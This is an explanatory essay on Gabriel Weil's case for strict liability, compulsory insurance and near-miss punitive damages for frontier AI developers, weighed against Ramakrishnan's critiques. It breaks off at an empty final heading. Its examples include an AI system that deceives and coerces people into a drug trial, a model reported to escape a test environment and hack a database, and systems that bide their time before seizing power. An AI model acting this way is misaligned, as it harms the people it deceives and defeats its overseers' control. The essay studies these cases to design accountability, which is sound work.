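# Gabriel Weil's case for using tort liability and punitive damages against catastrophic AI risk

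## Who Gabriel Weil is and why he chose liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor at Touro University on Long Island, New York, works on using civil liability to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe. He proposes that companies building advanced AI pay for the harm their systems do to other people, even if the companies were careful. Courts could award extra damages when a small accident revealed that a system could easily have caused a disaster too large for anyone to pay for. Developers would also have to buy liability insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous systems. Little of this is US law today, so Weil is asking judges and legislators to change a good deal.

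Weil came to AI from climate policy. According to the Institute for Law & AI's profile, *Prof Gabriel Weil*, he studied physics and political science before law, and he worked for the White House Council on Environmental Quality and for the Climate Leadership Council, a group that promotes a carbon tax. Touro Law Center hired him in 2022. Its announcement, *Dean Langan Appoints 3 New Faculty Members, 2 New Staff Members* (2022), listed climate law as his main interest and mentioned a critique of the Learned Hand formula. Under that formula, a person is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Weil argued that this test does too little to stop people from creating risks for others, and much of his later writing on AI starts from the same objection.

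Weil told Daniel Filan in an April 2024 interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that he had known about AI risk for over a decade but had thought of it as a technical problem and saw no role for himself. In the summer of 2023 he joined PIBBSS, a fellowship that pairs researchers from other disciplines with mentors in AI safety, as the only lawyer among fifteen to twenty fellows. He recalled in Touro Law Center's *Faculty Spotlight Gabriel Weil* that people without legal training were already discussing liability for AI without taking account of existing tort doctrine, which he taught.

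The result was an 80-page draft dated January 13, 2024, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024). In it, Weil argued that most of the expected harm from AI would come from catastrophes that could not be compensated, so ordinary damages give developers too little reason to be careful. He has since retitled the paper *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, and the *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish it in 2027. In his online summary of the draft, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he said he was highly confident in his account of existing US law and called his prescriptions much more controversial. He is now also a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, and he advises legislators. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, has given him a research grant.

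### Torts, damages and externalities

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. On AXRP, Weil gives the examples of a car accident, a punch in the face, and keying someone's car. In the United States, judges have made most tort law, case by case and state by state, though legislatures can override them.

The most familiar kind of tort suit is for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who hits a pedestrian while texting is negligent. But the inquiry tends to be narrow. If the driver was sober, attentive and within the speed limit, no court will ask whether the trip was worth the danger to pedestrians, or whether he could have taken a smaller car instead of an SUV.

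Under strict liability, people who cause harm must compensate the victim however careful they were. As Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, a neighbor whose pet tiger bites off your hand owes you compensation, and so does someone who blasts with dynamite and hits you with rubble. Courts apply this rule only to the few activities they class as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants training and deploying advanced AI to count as abnormally dangerous too.

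A plaintiff who wins collects compensatory damages, which are meant to make good the harm. For the pedestrian, they cover hospital bills, lost wages and a sum for pain, enough in theory to leave her as well off as if the car had never hit her. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. They usually reserve these for malice or recklessness, so a drunk driver who raced past a school might owe them. Weil cares more about an economic rationale. If only one victim in ten sues, a company that pays only compensatory damages pays for a tenth of the harm it does and can ignore the rest when it decides how careful to be. In the extreme case, a disaster bankrupts the company or ends the legal system, and nobody collects anything. Weil calls the danger of such a disaster an uninsurable risk. He would use punitive damages to make companies pay for that risk after near misses, which are smaller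 accidents that show the same system could have caused the catastrophe.

Weil's case rests on the economic idea of an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it. For example, when a commuter drives to work, other people breathe her car's exhaust. Similarly, when a company sells an AI system to a customer, its use may hurt a third person, and the price doesn't reflect that risk.

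On AXRP, Weil used a hypothetical bet to show how far a developer's interests can diverge from the world's. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of earning its developer $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. The expected profit is $50 billion. US regulators value an American life at about $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, and a one in a million chance of that is an expected loss of $80 billion. The bet is therefore bad for the world unless the system does at least $30 billion of good beyond its developer's profit. But a developer worth $1 trillion can lose only that $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1 million, and it should take the bet if it cares only about money. Weil does not think developers care only about money, but he doubts that good intentions will hold up against incentives of this size.

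### Liability against taxes and regulation

The textbook response to an externality is to make whoever creates it bear the cost. A tax is one way to do this, and Weil had advocated carbon taxes. Lawyers call choosing between such tools "instrument choice", a term Weil uses in the title of another paper, *Instrument Choice in AI Governance*. He passed over a tax for AI because he thinks both of the conditions that make a tax suitable for climate change are reversed for AI.

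A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, and governments can count tons. Economists disagree about how much damage each ton does, but once officials settle on a figure, they can multiply it by the number of tons emitted. But nobody can trace a particular harm to a particular emitter. A farmer who loses a crop to drought can't show that one power station's emissions were responsible, and would have to sue, as Weil puts it, more or less the whole world.

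AI risk has no unit to tax that is comparable to a ton of emissions. Two models of the same size can carry very different risks, depending on how much testing and safety research went into them, so a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount. But people harmed by AI should often be able to identify the system that hurt them and the company that built it. Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money and time it takes to build a system that reliably does what its makers intend. Weil would like liability to work as a tax on misalignment, and hopes it would be larger than the alignment tax.

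Punitive damages for uninsurable risk require an estimate of how likely the catastrophe was, which is close to the number the tax collector lacked. Weil acknowledges this difficulty in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He answers that every policy for reducing AI risk needs such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury makes its estimate later, after a specific system has failed in a specific way and everyone has learned something from the failure. He seems right that juries would know more than tax collectors, but this leaves open whether they would know enough.

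Weil argued against relying on prescriptive regulation, meaning rules that tell developers which precautions to take, because nobody in 2024 knew how to build a system that would stay safe at any level of capability. He saw no set of rules that would ensure safety, short of a global ban on models above some threshold. The companies have most of the expertise, so he would make failure expensive for them and leave them to work out how to avoid it.

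Weil most wants to influence what an AI company does when tests suggest that a new model has dangerous abilities and may be misaligned. Someone at the company might propose a cheap round of extra training that would remove the particular behavior the testers noticed but almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place. Retraining from an earlier version would cost more, and waiting until researchers have better tools for inspecting models would cost much more. Weil hopes that the people arguing for caution could say it is also the profitable choice.

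A rule could in principle require the right choice, but someone would first have to know what that choice was. Weil thinks regulation is good at spreading established safety practices but poor at making companies look for new ones. He thinks negligence has the same weakness, because reasonable care usually means following established practices. Under strict liability, a developer gains from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, including ones nobody has invented yet.

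Filan suggested to Weil that the argument depends on who knows what, since regulation looks best when the regulator knows things the labs do not. Weil replied that Filan might well know better than the people at OpenAI, but that he did not think Congress did. That reply is weaker than it sounds, because a rule need not solve the whole problem to be worth having. It could require every developer to run tests that the more careful ones already run. Weil grants that some rules of this kind would pass a cost-benefit test, and adds that a company expecting to pay for its accidents would probably follow them anyway. He does not object to them as long as they do not displace lawsuits. He even likes one form of licensing, in which the regulator decides how much insurance a system needs and the developer must find an insurer willing to provide it.

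### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Others who take catastrophic risk seriously give liability a smaller job. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, call its role important but subsidiary. It should fill the gap until the United States regulates frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, and should support the regulations after that. If they had to choose one or the other, they would probably choose regulation. (Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale; his co-authors work with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization in Oxford.)

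They see advantages in tort law. Courts can judge each case on its facts while written rules go out of date, and a company will find it harder to capture the courts of many states than a single agency. But they doubt that tort law can handle very large harms, since a company cannot pay more than it has and so has no financial reason to guard against anything beyond that. Weil accepts this as a description of existing law but objects that they treat it as permanent. He argues that punitive damages in near misses could cover the risks that compensatory damages don't.

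They also worry about speed. Years or even decades can pass between filing a claim and a final judgment, and most viable claims settle before a court says anything new about the law. Weil's answer is to legislate, because a statute can establish the liability in advance. He thinks developers will respond to the expectation of paying before anyone has paid. He says explicitly that he is not arguing for judge-made law.

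Van der Merwe and colleagues also point out that liability deters only people who believe they are running a risk. The companies keenest to deploy may be those that most badly underestimate the danger. Weil's answer is compulsory insurance, which brings in a professionally cautious underwriter. A developer could not deploy without either a policy or investors willing to put up the money instead. Van der Merwe and colleagues had also considered insurance but were less sure of it, because insurers usually cap payouts and may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe. If they are right, Weil's requirement would begin to resemble a ban, stopping safe systems along with dangerous ones.

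The two sides also differ over innovation. AI development has benefits that developers do not capture, and a company that pays for all the harm but collects only part of the benefit will develop too little. For example, a project might be worth $100 million to society, earn its developer $40 million, and carry an expected harm of $60 million. Society would gain $40 million on balance, but a strictly liable developer would lose $20 million and drop the project. Weil would subsidize the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and he notes that Congress already spends billions this way. That is a reasonable answer if the subsidies go to the right projects. Without them, his claim that strict liability discourages innovation only when the risks exceed the benefits is not true.

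Weil says less about causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a thief who uses an AI system to steal a woman's bank login. She may never find out that AI was involved, let alone whose. Weil says only that AI harms are likely to be traceable "though not perfectly so". Cases like hers matter to his scheme because a near miss can't lead to damages unless someone traces it to its source.

His last complaint concerns nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of nuclear operators and required them to insure up to the cap, leaving the public to bear any losses above it. Weil's opponents mention the act only as an example of a legislature reshaping tort law, but he takes them to be suggesting it as a model for AI. He rejects that model, arguing that a cap on damages does little harm with reactors because engineers know how to make them safe and regulators can insist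 on it. Nobody has that knowledge about AI, he argues, so the fear of unlimited damages is needed instead.

Both sides want legislation, and both would keep some mixture of lawsuits and rules. Tort law is appealing as a gap-filler partly because it already exists and needs no vote in Congress, but the centerpiece of Weil's proposal mostly lacks this advantage. The insurance requirement needs a statute, and he thinks courts are unlikely to change punitive damages on their own. State legislatures could enact much of his program, which makes it easier to start than a federal licensing agency, but it still requires new laws that must compete with others. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, the abstract of a talk he gave at Harvard in February 2026, still describes liability as the "central pillar".

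### Where Weil thinks liability fails

Liability is the centerpiece of Weil's approach, but *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) identifies areas where other policies are needed. One is safety research. A company that discovers a better way to align its models cannot easily keep the method secret, and its rivals can use the method without limiting the company's own use of it. This makes the research a public good, which markets produce too little of. Damages do not reward a company for helping its competitors avoid harm, so Weil suggests supporting safety research through prizes, subsidies and private philanthropy.

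Some harms never lead to a lawsuit. If AI-generated misinformation distorts an election, no single voter has an injury of the kind tort law compensates. Other harms are too indirect for a court to assign liability. In Weil's 2024 example, Meta publishes a model that anyone can download. If terrorists modified it and built a bioweapon, a court might plausibly hold Meta liable. But suppose Chinese companies learn from the model and catch up, OpenAI hurries in response, and OpenAI's next system hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that injury, so Weil thinks direct regulation of open models may be warranted. He also concedes that punitive damages will do nothing about a catastrophe that isn't preceded by near misses.

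If one state or country imposes strong liability, AI companies may move to another. They would still be liable for injuries they caused in the place they left, but a judgment is hard to collect from a company with no assets there. Treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments would help. The most important one would be between the United States and China, which Weil admits may not be feasible.

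Governments are the hardest defendants to deter with liability. Under sovereign immunity, people can sue a government only where it has consented, and taxpayers cover any damages. Officials respond more to politics than to damages. Liability would therefore do little to restrain a government's own use of AI, and even less if the state nationalized the leading laboratories as their systems grew more powerful. Weil points out that nationalization would also weaken most forms of administrative regulation.

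## Holding a developer liable without proof of negligence

On the podcast AXRP, Weil gave an example of the kind of accident he has in mind. A company puts an AI system in charge of testing a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough willing participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them suffer serious side effects. Suppose an injured participant sues the developer. Under current US law, she could claim negligence or products liability, but Weil expects that she would usually lose on both. He wants courts to let her claim strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity.

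### Proving negligence

The woman must name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented her injury. She might be able to if Anthropic and Google DeepMind routinely took some precaution that the developer of her system did not. If every company followed the same practices, she can't name one, because nobody knows how to build a system that reliably avoids this kind of behavior. She may argue that the developer should not have built the system, or should have built a more limited one for scientific work, but Weil says courts don't usually consider such arguments.

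The plaintiff must also show that the developer's lapse caused her injury. If the developer skimped on testing, she has to show that proper testing would have exposed the fault and led the developer to fix the model or withhold it. Weil argues that this will be hard because no one can trace the harmful behavior through the model's inner workings.

Ramakrishnan, who with two co-authors cast tort law as a gap-filler in 2024, defends negligence against both charges in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that a decision to sell something can itself be negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it markets a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He also looked for cases in which an AI developer had pleaded that its model's dangerous behavior was impossible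 to predict or prevent, and found none; the developers pleaded that they had been careful. On causation, he notes that judges have often relaxed the burden of proof where it would have defeated a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, such as asbestos victims.

Ramakrishnan seems right that Weil overstates the law. In a July 2026 manuscript, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, Weil wrote that negligence "has no purchase" where no reasonable precaution was available, and the drug case is a counterexample. But that case is a weak precedent for the woman, because millions of people benefit from general-purpose models and she could hardly prove that the one in her case was too harmful for anyone to use.

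Ramakrishnan agrees that plaintiffs like her need help and proposes what he calls a behavioral malfunction doctrine. If a model did something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a human, or plainly violated people's expectations of safety, the plaintiff could go to the jury on that fact alone. She would not need an expert on AI testing, which matters because many such experts have worked for the big developers or depend on them for access. The jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. The idea extends res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it. The drug trial would be an easy case, since a human recruiter who did the same thing would be committing fraud.

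This would solve much of the problem of proof without strict liability. But a developer that proved it had followed established practices would still pay nothing, which is Weil's other complaint about negligence.

### Three kinds of product defect

Products liability is strict in name, but it covers only the commercial sale or distribution of products, and courts have not settled whether software is a product. In 2025 a federal trial court in Florida held that a Character.AI chatbot was a product. Even so, the woman would have no products liability claim if the developer had run the trial itself with a model it had never sold. Ramakrishnan gives a real example of this gap, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's database.

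If she gets past this, she could claim a manufacturing defect, which is a departure from the maker's own specifications, such as a loose wheel on a new car. The maker is liable for such a defect however good its quality control was. The equivalent for AI would be a copy of a model with the wrong weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Weil doesn't expect AI to hurt people this way. She could also claim a warning defect, which is a failure to tell people about a danger. Weil thinks some suits on this ground could succeed, but a warning doesn't make a dangerous system safe, and the woman would probably never have seen it.

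That leaves design defects, for which a plaintiff usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, a summary of American law that courts often follow, moved design-defect law toward weighing risks against benefits, and so closer to negligence. In theory the jury judges the product and not the people who made it, but whether an alternative is reasonable depends on its cost and on what engineers know how to do. The woman still can't describe a safe design, because nobody has one.

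Weil's account fits some states better than others. Under California's standard jury instructions, a plaintiff only has to show that the design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The developer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Some courts also treat a product as defective if it is less safe than consumers expect, and few people would expect software running a drug trial to lie to the patients. Ramakrishnan says this consumer-expectations test is arguably the only truly strict form of design-defect liability. He is open to something like it for egregious behavior by AI systems, but he worries that jurors looking for a better design may overlook carelessness in testing or monitoring.

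### Whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous

Under the third and latest Restatement, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.

Foreseeability is the easiest part to show, since the heads of AI companies have warned about the danger themselves. Whether the risk is highly significant depends on how seriously a judge takes the arguments about catastrophe. A small probability of an enormous harm can be enough, but Weil admits that courts do not yet see AI this way. The harm must also be physical, so strict liability would not help people whom an AI system defrauds or distresses. Negligence law usually doesn't cover them either, and Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend it so that it does.

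Weil's argument is strongest on reasonable care. If nobody knows how to make these systems reliably safe, much of the danger remains even when a developer is careful. The same gap in knowledge that defeats the woman's negligence claim therefore supports holding the developer liable without proof of negligence. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* similarly argues that models are getting better at exploiting security flaws and that their guardrails are bound to be imperfect.

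But the condition covers everyone's care, including customers'. A model that is dangerous only in the hands of criminals would be safe if everyone behaved reasonably. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to hold sellers of guns and other dangerous items strictly liable, because the danger comes from improper use. So Weil's argument is much stronger for systems that cause harm on their own than for systems that people misuse.

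The requirement that an activity not be in common usage poses a problem now that more than a billion people use AI. One answer is that Weil would apply strict liability to training and deploying frontier models, not to using them, and only a few companies train them. But the Restatement's commentary treats power lines and gas mains as in common usage even where one company runs them all, because they reach most people's homes. Deploying a popular chatbot looks similar, though training an unreleased model does not. Weil could also define the activity by its danger, as he does when he refers to systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals. Ramakrishnan expects that even this activity will become harder to call uncommon as more developers become able to build such systems. A plaintiff would have a better chance in a state that follows the second Restatement, where common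 usage is only one of six factors the judge weighs, or under a statute that drops the requirement.

Weil thinks courts could and should take this step without a legislature, but he does not expect them to do so by default. A critic wrote on an online forum that even Weil accepted that advanced AI was very unlikely to fit the legal definition. Weil denied this and quoted his paper, in which he had written that strict liability for software development would extend existing law significantly but would be consistent with the reasons behind the doctrine. His position is coherent, since an activity can fit a definition that judges are reluctant to apply to it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, also doubts that courts will adopt strict liability for AI.

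### Foreseeability, misuse and shared blame

Even under strict liability, a developer is liable only for harm closely enough connected to what it did. On AXRP, Weil gave the example of a driver who cuts you off and delays you by thirty seconds. Two miles later, another car hits you at an intersection. Without the delay, you would not have been there at that moment, but courts won't make the first driver pay, because he could not have foreseen that collision.

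With AI, the outcome depends on how generally a court describes the harm. A developer can easily foresee that a misaligned system might hurt someone, but probably not that it will coerce people into a drug trial. Under existing law, the plaintiff only has to show that the general type of harm was foreseeable, but judges have wide discretion in defining that type. Weil wants them to define it broadly. There is no single precedent for them to overturn, so he would be relying on many judges to use their discretion in the same way.

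A criminal's deliberate act often relieves whoever made it possible of liability, but not if the danger of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's supreme court held that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and killing people with it. A court could reason similarly about a model that can help build a bioweapon. But that reasoning comes from negligence law, and a rule that made developers pay for every misuse would go much too far. Few people would want a developer to pay in the case Ramakrishnan imagines, where a model is so good at teaching programming that a user learns to hack and empties a stranger's crypto wallet.

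Weil uses Meta's open model to show where he thinks liability stops. Meta might be liable if terrorists built a bioweapon with Llama 4, but not if a rival's rushed system injured someone. Meta's release would have contributed to both harms, but in the second case several other companies would have made their own decisions between the release and the injury.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also make it harder for victims to prove which model hurt them. A company can keep records of how people use a model it runs online, but it can't track the copies they download. Ramakrishnan fears that liability therefore rewards developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. He thinks strict liability makes this problem worse, since under negligence a jury could at least count the decision to release the weights against the developer.

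Often one company makes a model, another fine-tunes it (trains it further for a particular task) and a third deploys it. On AXRP, Weil said a victim could potentially sue all three. Strict liability would apply to any company whose step was abnormally dangerous, and negligence to the others. Suppose the damages are $10 million, the jury assigns 60% to the maker, 30% to the fine-tuner and 10% to the deployer, and the fine-tuner is bankrupt. In states with joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole $10 million from the maker, which can then try to recover the other companies' shares. In states where each defendant owes only its own share, the victim gets $7 million from the maker and deployer.

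Ramakrishnan objects to making developers strictly liable for what others do to their models. If a university carelessly fine-tunes a sound model into a bad diagnostic tool, he thinks the original developer should be liable only if it had some reason to expect carelessness. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risk, takes a middle position, keeping the developer responsible for modifications that it knew or should have known the release would enable. This could cover many modifications to an open-weight model.

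### Innovation and public benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it discourages uses of AI that mostly benefit people other than the developer, and he does not think Weil's proposed subsidies would fix this. The subsidies would not affect many important decisions, because developers also decide what a model will do after its release. Suppose a model answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. Each answer is worth $10 to the person asking and earns the developer almost nothing, but one in a million leads to a death that costs the developer $5 million. The expected liability is $5 per answer. Each answer gives society a net benefit of $5 but loses the developer about $5, so the developer will train the model to refuse. A general grant to the company would not change this, since refusing would still save it $5 per question. The government would have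 to subsidize the answers themselves, and Ramakrishnan doubts that it could work out which ones deserved the money. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing if giving the answer was reasonable.

This is a good objection to strict liability for everything an AI system does, but Weil's proposal is narrower. He would limit strict liability to harms that arise from whatever makes the activity abnormally dangerous, which probably excludes ordinary medical advice. Ramakrishnan anticipates this answer and doubts that courts could draw the line. An ability to attack a power grid unaided might count as abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether an ability to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would. Defenders use the same abilities to find and repair flaws, so a court could end up penalizing a release that made people safer on balance. Weil has not answered this point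 about particular capabilities, and subsidies for broad kinds of development do not resolve it.

Weil also argues that strict liability is easier to apply. A court would not have to decide what a reasonable AI company would have done, in a field where the defendants employ most of the experts. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts would stop considering that question. When a troubled teenager kills himself after long conversations with a chatbot, it may be unclear whether the chatbot caused his death. Judges now tend to be more lenient about causation when they have strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan suspects that under strict liability they would either keep doing this without admitting it or dismiss more cases. Weil's argument is stronger when the cause is obvious, as in the drug trial.

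### Insolvency and disclosure

Economists have long known that strict liability can give a company that can't pay full damages weaker incentives than negligence does. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but one disaster would do $1 trillion in damage and the other $5 trillion. The more dangerous release is also more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would cost the company everything it has, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the company might survive a disaster if it had chosen the safer release, because a jury might find that it had acted reasonably.

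That is a serious objection to strict liability on its own, but Weil would combine strict liability with compulsory insurance and with punitive damages after near misses. If the disaster also destroyed the courts, a negligence rule would deter the developer no better than strict liability.

Ramakrishnan also thinks that liability of any kind discourages developers from investigating the dangers of their own systems. A worrying test result can help a plaintiff prove that the system caused her injury. It can also prove that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Strict liability reduces this discouragement a little, because the plaintiff no longer needs evidence of carelessness. But it makes evidence of causation more damaging to the company, since causation may be all she has left to prove. Society depends on developers to discover these risks, and US law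 does little to make them investigate.

Legislatures could respond by imposing extra damages on a developer that failed to look for, or disclose, a harm it had caused. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent investigators. Ramakrishnan thinks these ideas are worth considering but doubts they would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and he wants officials or independent experts to have the power to check that developers are investigating the risks before anyone gets hurt. Weil's insurance requirement might help, because an insurer could demand test results before writing a policy. But Weil has not answered the objection directly, and the punitive damages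 he favors would give developers another reason not to investigate.

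## Calculating damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

Even under strict liability, compensatory damages give a developer no financial reason to care how far the harm from a disaster exceeds what the developer can pay. Insurance raises that limit, but Weil doubts that any policy would pay for a million deaths. He proposes punitive damages after near misses to account for the harm above the limit.

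### The clinical trial

Weil assigns numbers to the case of the AI system that deceives and coerces people into a drug trial. The drug causes $100,000 of harm to each of 100 patients, so the developer owes $10 million in compensatory damages. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the developer owes another $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each patient.

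The host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms* pressed Weil on what this accident was a near miss for, which may not be obvious. Weil answered that it depends on what the system could do. This system's only goal was to finish a six-month study. A system with longer-term goals might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something far worse. The jury should find a small risk if the system could do little beyond recruiting patients, but a large one if it could have built a bioweapon, because the developer would have had no good reason to be sure that it would fail in such a limited way.

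A patient with a $100,000 injury would collect a $20 million windfall. In his 2024 draft, Weil considers legislation to send part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund. This would not weaken the deterrent, since the developer would pay the same amount whoever receives it.

### The formula

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for dividing the punitive damages among plaintiffs:

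S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive award to one plaintiff.
- N is the total uninsurable harm to expect from the developer's conduct, meaning the probability of each possible catastrophe times its size, added together.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the system.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they cut the uninsurable risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.
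- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion and each patient suffered one hundredth of the compensable harm. If all the injuries happened the same way, EP equals EA and the last fraction is 1. The formula then gives $20 million, as it should.

Now suppose that the system's lies injured half the patients and a dosing error injured the other half. Teaching the system not to lie would probably do more to prevent a catastrophe than teaching it to calculate doses. If the elasticity is 1 for the first group and 0.2 for the second, the harm-weighted average is 0.6. The total is still $2 billion, but each patient in the first group gets about $33.3 million and each in the second about $6.7 million.

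The elasticities therefore determine which accidents lead to larger damages, but they don't change the total. If every injury has an elasticity of 0.2, EP/EA is again 1 and the developer owes the full $2 billion, even though preventing such injuries would do little to prevent a catastrophe. In a reply to online commenters, Weil wrote that punitive damages should be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. The formula as written does not include that limit.

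### Two meanings of total harm

Weil describes CT as the total *expected* compensable harm, but he also says that estimating it only requires working out how much harm the system has actually done. The difference matters if the near miss was unlikely. Weil does not work through such a case, and the following numbers are not his. Suppose that, when the developer deployed the system, there was a 25% chance of the accident in the drug trial and a 75% chance of no compensable harm.

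| Meaning of CT | CT | Award per patient | Total after a near miss | Developer's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm actually done | $10 million | $20 million | $2 billion | $500 million |
| Harm expected in advance | $2.5 million | $80 million | $8 billion | $2 billion |

If CT means harm actually done, the developer creates an expected loss of $2 billion but expects to pay for only a quarter of it. If it means harm expected in advance, the awards are four times as large, which makes up for the three times in four when nobody sues.

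Harm expected in advance fits Weil's aims better. He writes that a developer that reduces compensable harm without reducing N should generally expect to pay as much in punitive damages as before, which is true only if awards grow as near misses become rarer. But his own figure of $20 million per patient fits this meaning only if the accident was certain to happen, so his example probably understates what developers would owe under his scheme.

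The larger awards also follow an argument made in the late 1990s by the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky of Stanford and Steven Shavell of Harvard, that punitive damages should make up for a defendant's chance of escaping liability. If only one in four victims of a $100,000 injury collects, each who does should receive $400,000, so that the defendant pays for all the harm. Weil extends this reasoning from injuries that don't reach court to catastrophes that did not happen.

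### When near misses are too rare

The rarer near misses are, the larger the awards have to be, and at some point the developer can't pay them. Weil gave The Cognitive Revolution the example of a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, where the most anyone could pay is $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. If the chance of a near miss is 1%, ten times that of the catastrophe, a $1 trillion award makes the developer's expected payment $10 billion too. If near misses are any less likely, no collectible award is large enough. Weil adds that a smaller expected payment might still achieve most of the safety if the necessary precautions are cheap.

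Weil also worries that developers might prevent small accidents, or near misses, without reducing the risk of a catastrophe. If damages rise as near misses become rarer, this saves developers no money at first. But in the clinical trial example, a developer that could pay at most $10 billion would reach that limit once the chance of a near miss fell below 20%. Making near misses even rarer would then save it money without making a catastrophe less likely.

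Weil's approach may work least well for the most capable systems. On AXRP, Filan suggested that such a system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. Weil replied that some systems might try to seize power and fail, or be too short-sighted to bide their time, but he acknowledged real uncertainty about this. Where near misses are unlikely, he would let a regulator ask a court to block the system. He would do the same where the risk is too large to pay for, such as a 5% chance of human extinction, but he expects this to be politically very difficult.

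### How a jury would estimate the risk

Weil suggests that experts estimate N by testing the system for particular routes to catastrophe. For each route, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system could release a bioweapon, a 1% chance that it would if it could, and the release would cause $1 trillion of harm. That route adds $1 billion to N. The sum over all tested routes is a minimum, because the testers may have missed some.

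The jury must estimate the risk as it should have appeared when the developer trained or deployed the system. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* lets experts use the accident to choose which routes to catastrophe to examine, but not to revise their probabilities. This weakens Weil's argument that juries will know more than regulators, since jurors would have to ignore much of what the accident taught everyone. On AXRP, Weil let jurors use a little more of that evidence, saying that the way a system failed can reveal what its developer should have known. Jurors may find it hard to separate what the developer should have known from what people learned only because of the accident.

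Weil expects each side to bring its own experts, and he notes that juries already put figures on pain and suffering. He thinks their estimates can be noisy as long as they are right on average. But two experts on AI risk can easily differ by a factor of a thousand. The errors also don't cancel out, because a company can't pay more than it has when a jury guesses too high, so high guesses don't fully make up for low ones.

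Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has proposed a more mechanical rule to limit the discretion of judges and juries. A court would check for a list of warning signs and multiply the damages by a fixed number for each one present. If that number were 3, the damages for an accident with four warning signs would be 81 times as high as with none. Weil objects that the rule gives every sign equal weight and that many of them, such as whether a system improves itself, are matters of degree. Juries would therefore still have a lot of discretion, and the damages would only loosely track the risk. He would welcome a law setting a simpler formula if someone found a good one, but he doesn't think anyone has.

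Measuring the harm from a catastrophe is also a legal problem. When someone dies, the estate can sue for losses before death, such as hospital bills, and close relatives can sue for their own losses. In almost every state, nobody can sue for the value of the life to the person who died. Taken literally, these rules would set the damages for a quick and painless human extinction at zero, since no relatives would survive. Weil doubts that any court would go that far, but he worries that juries will undervalue catastrophes that mainly kill people. The $1 trillion in his example equals 100,000 deaths at the $10 million per life that regulators use, or more deaths at the lower values common in tort cases. He wants states to amend their wrongful-death statutes.

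### Malice, recklessness and due process

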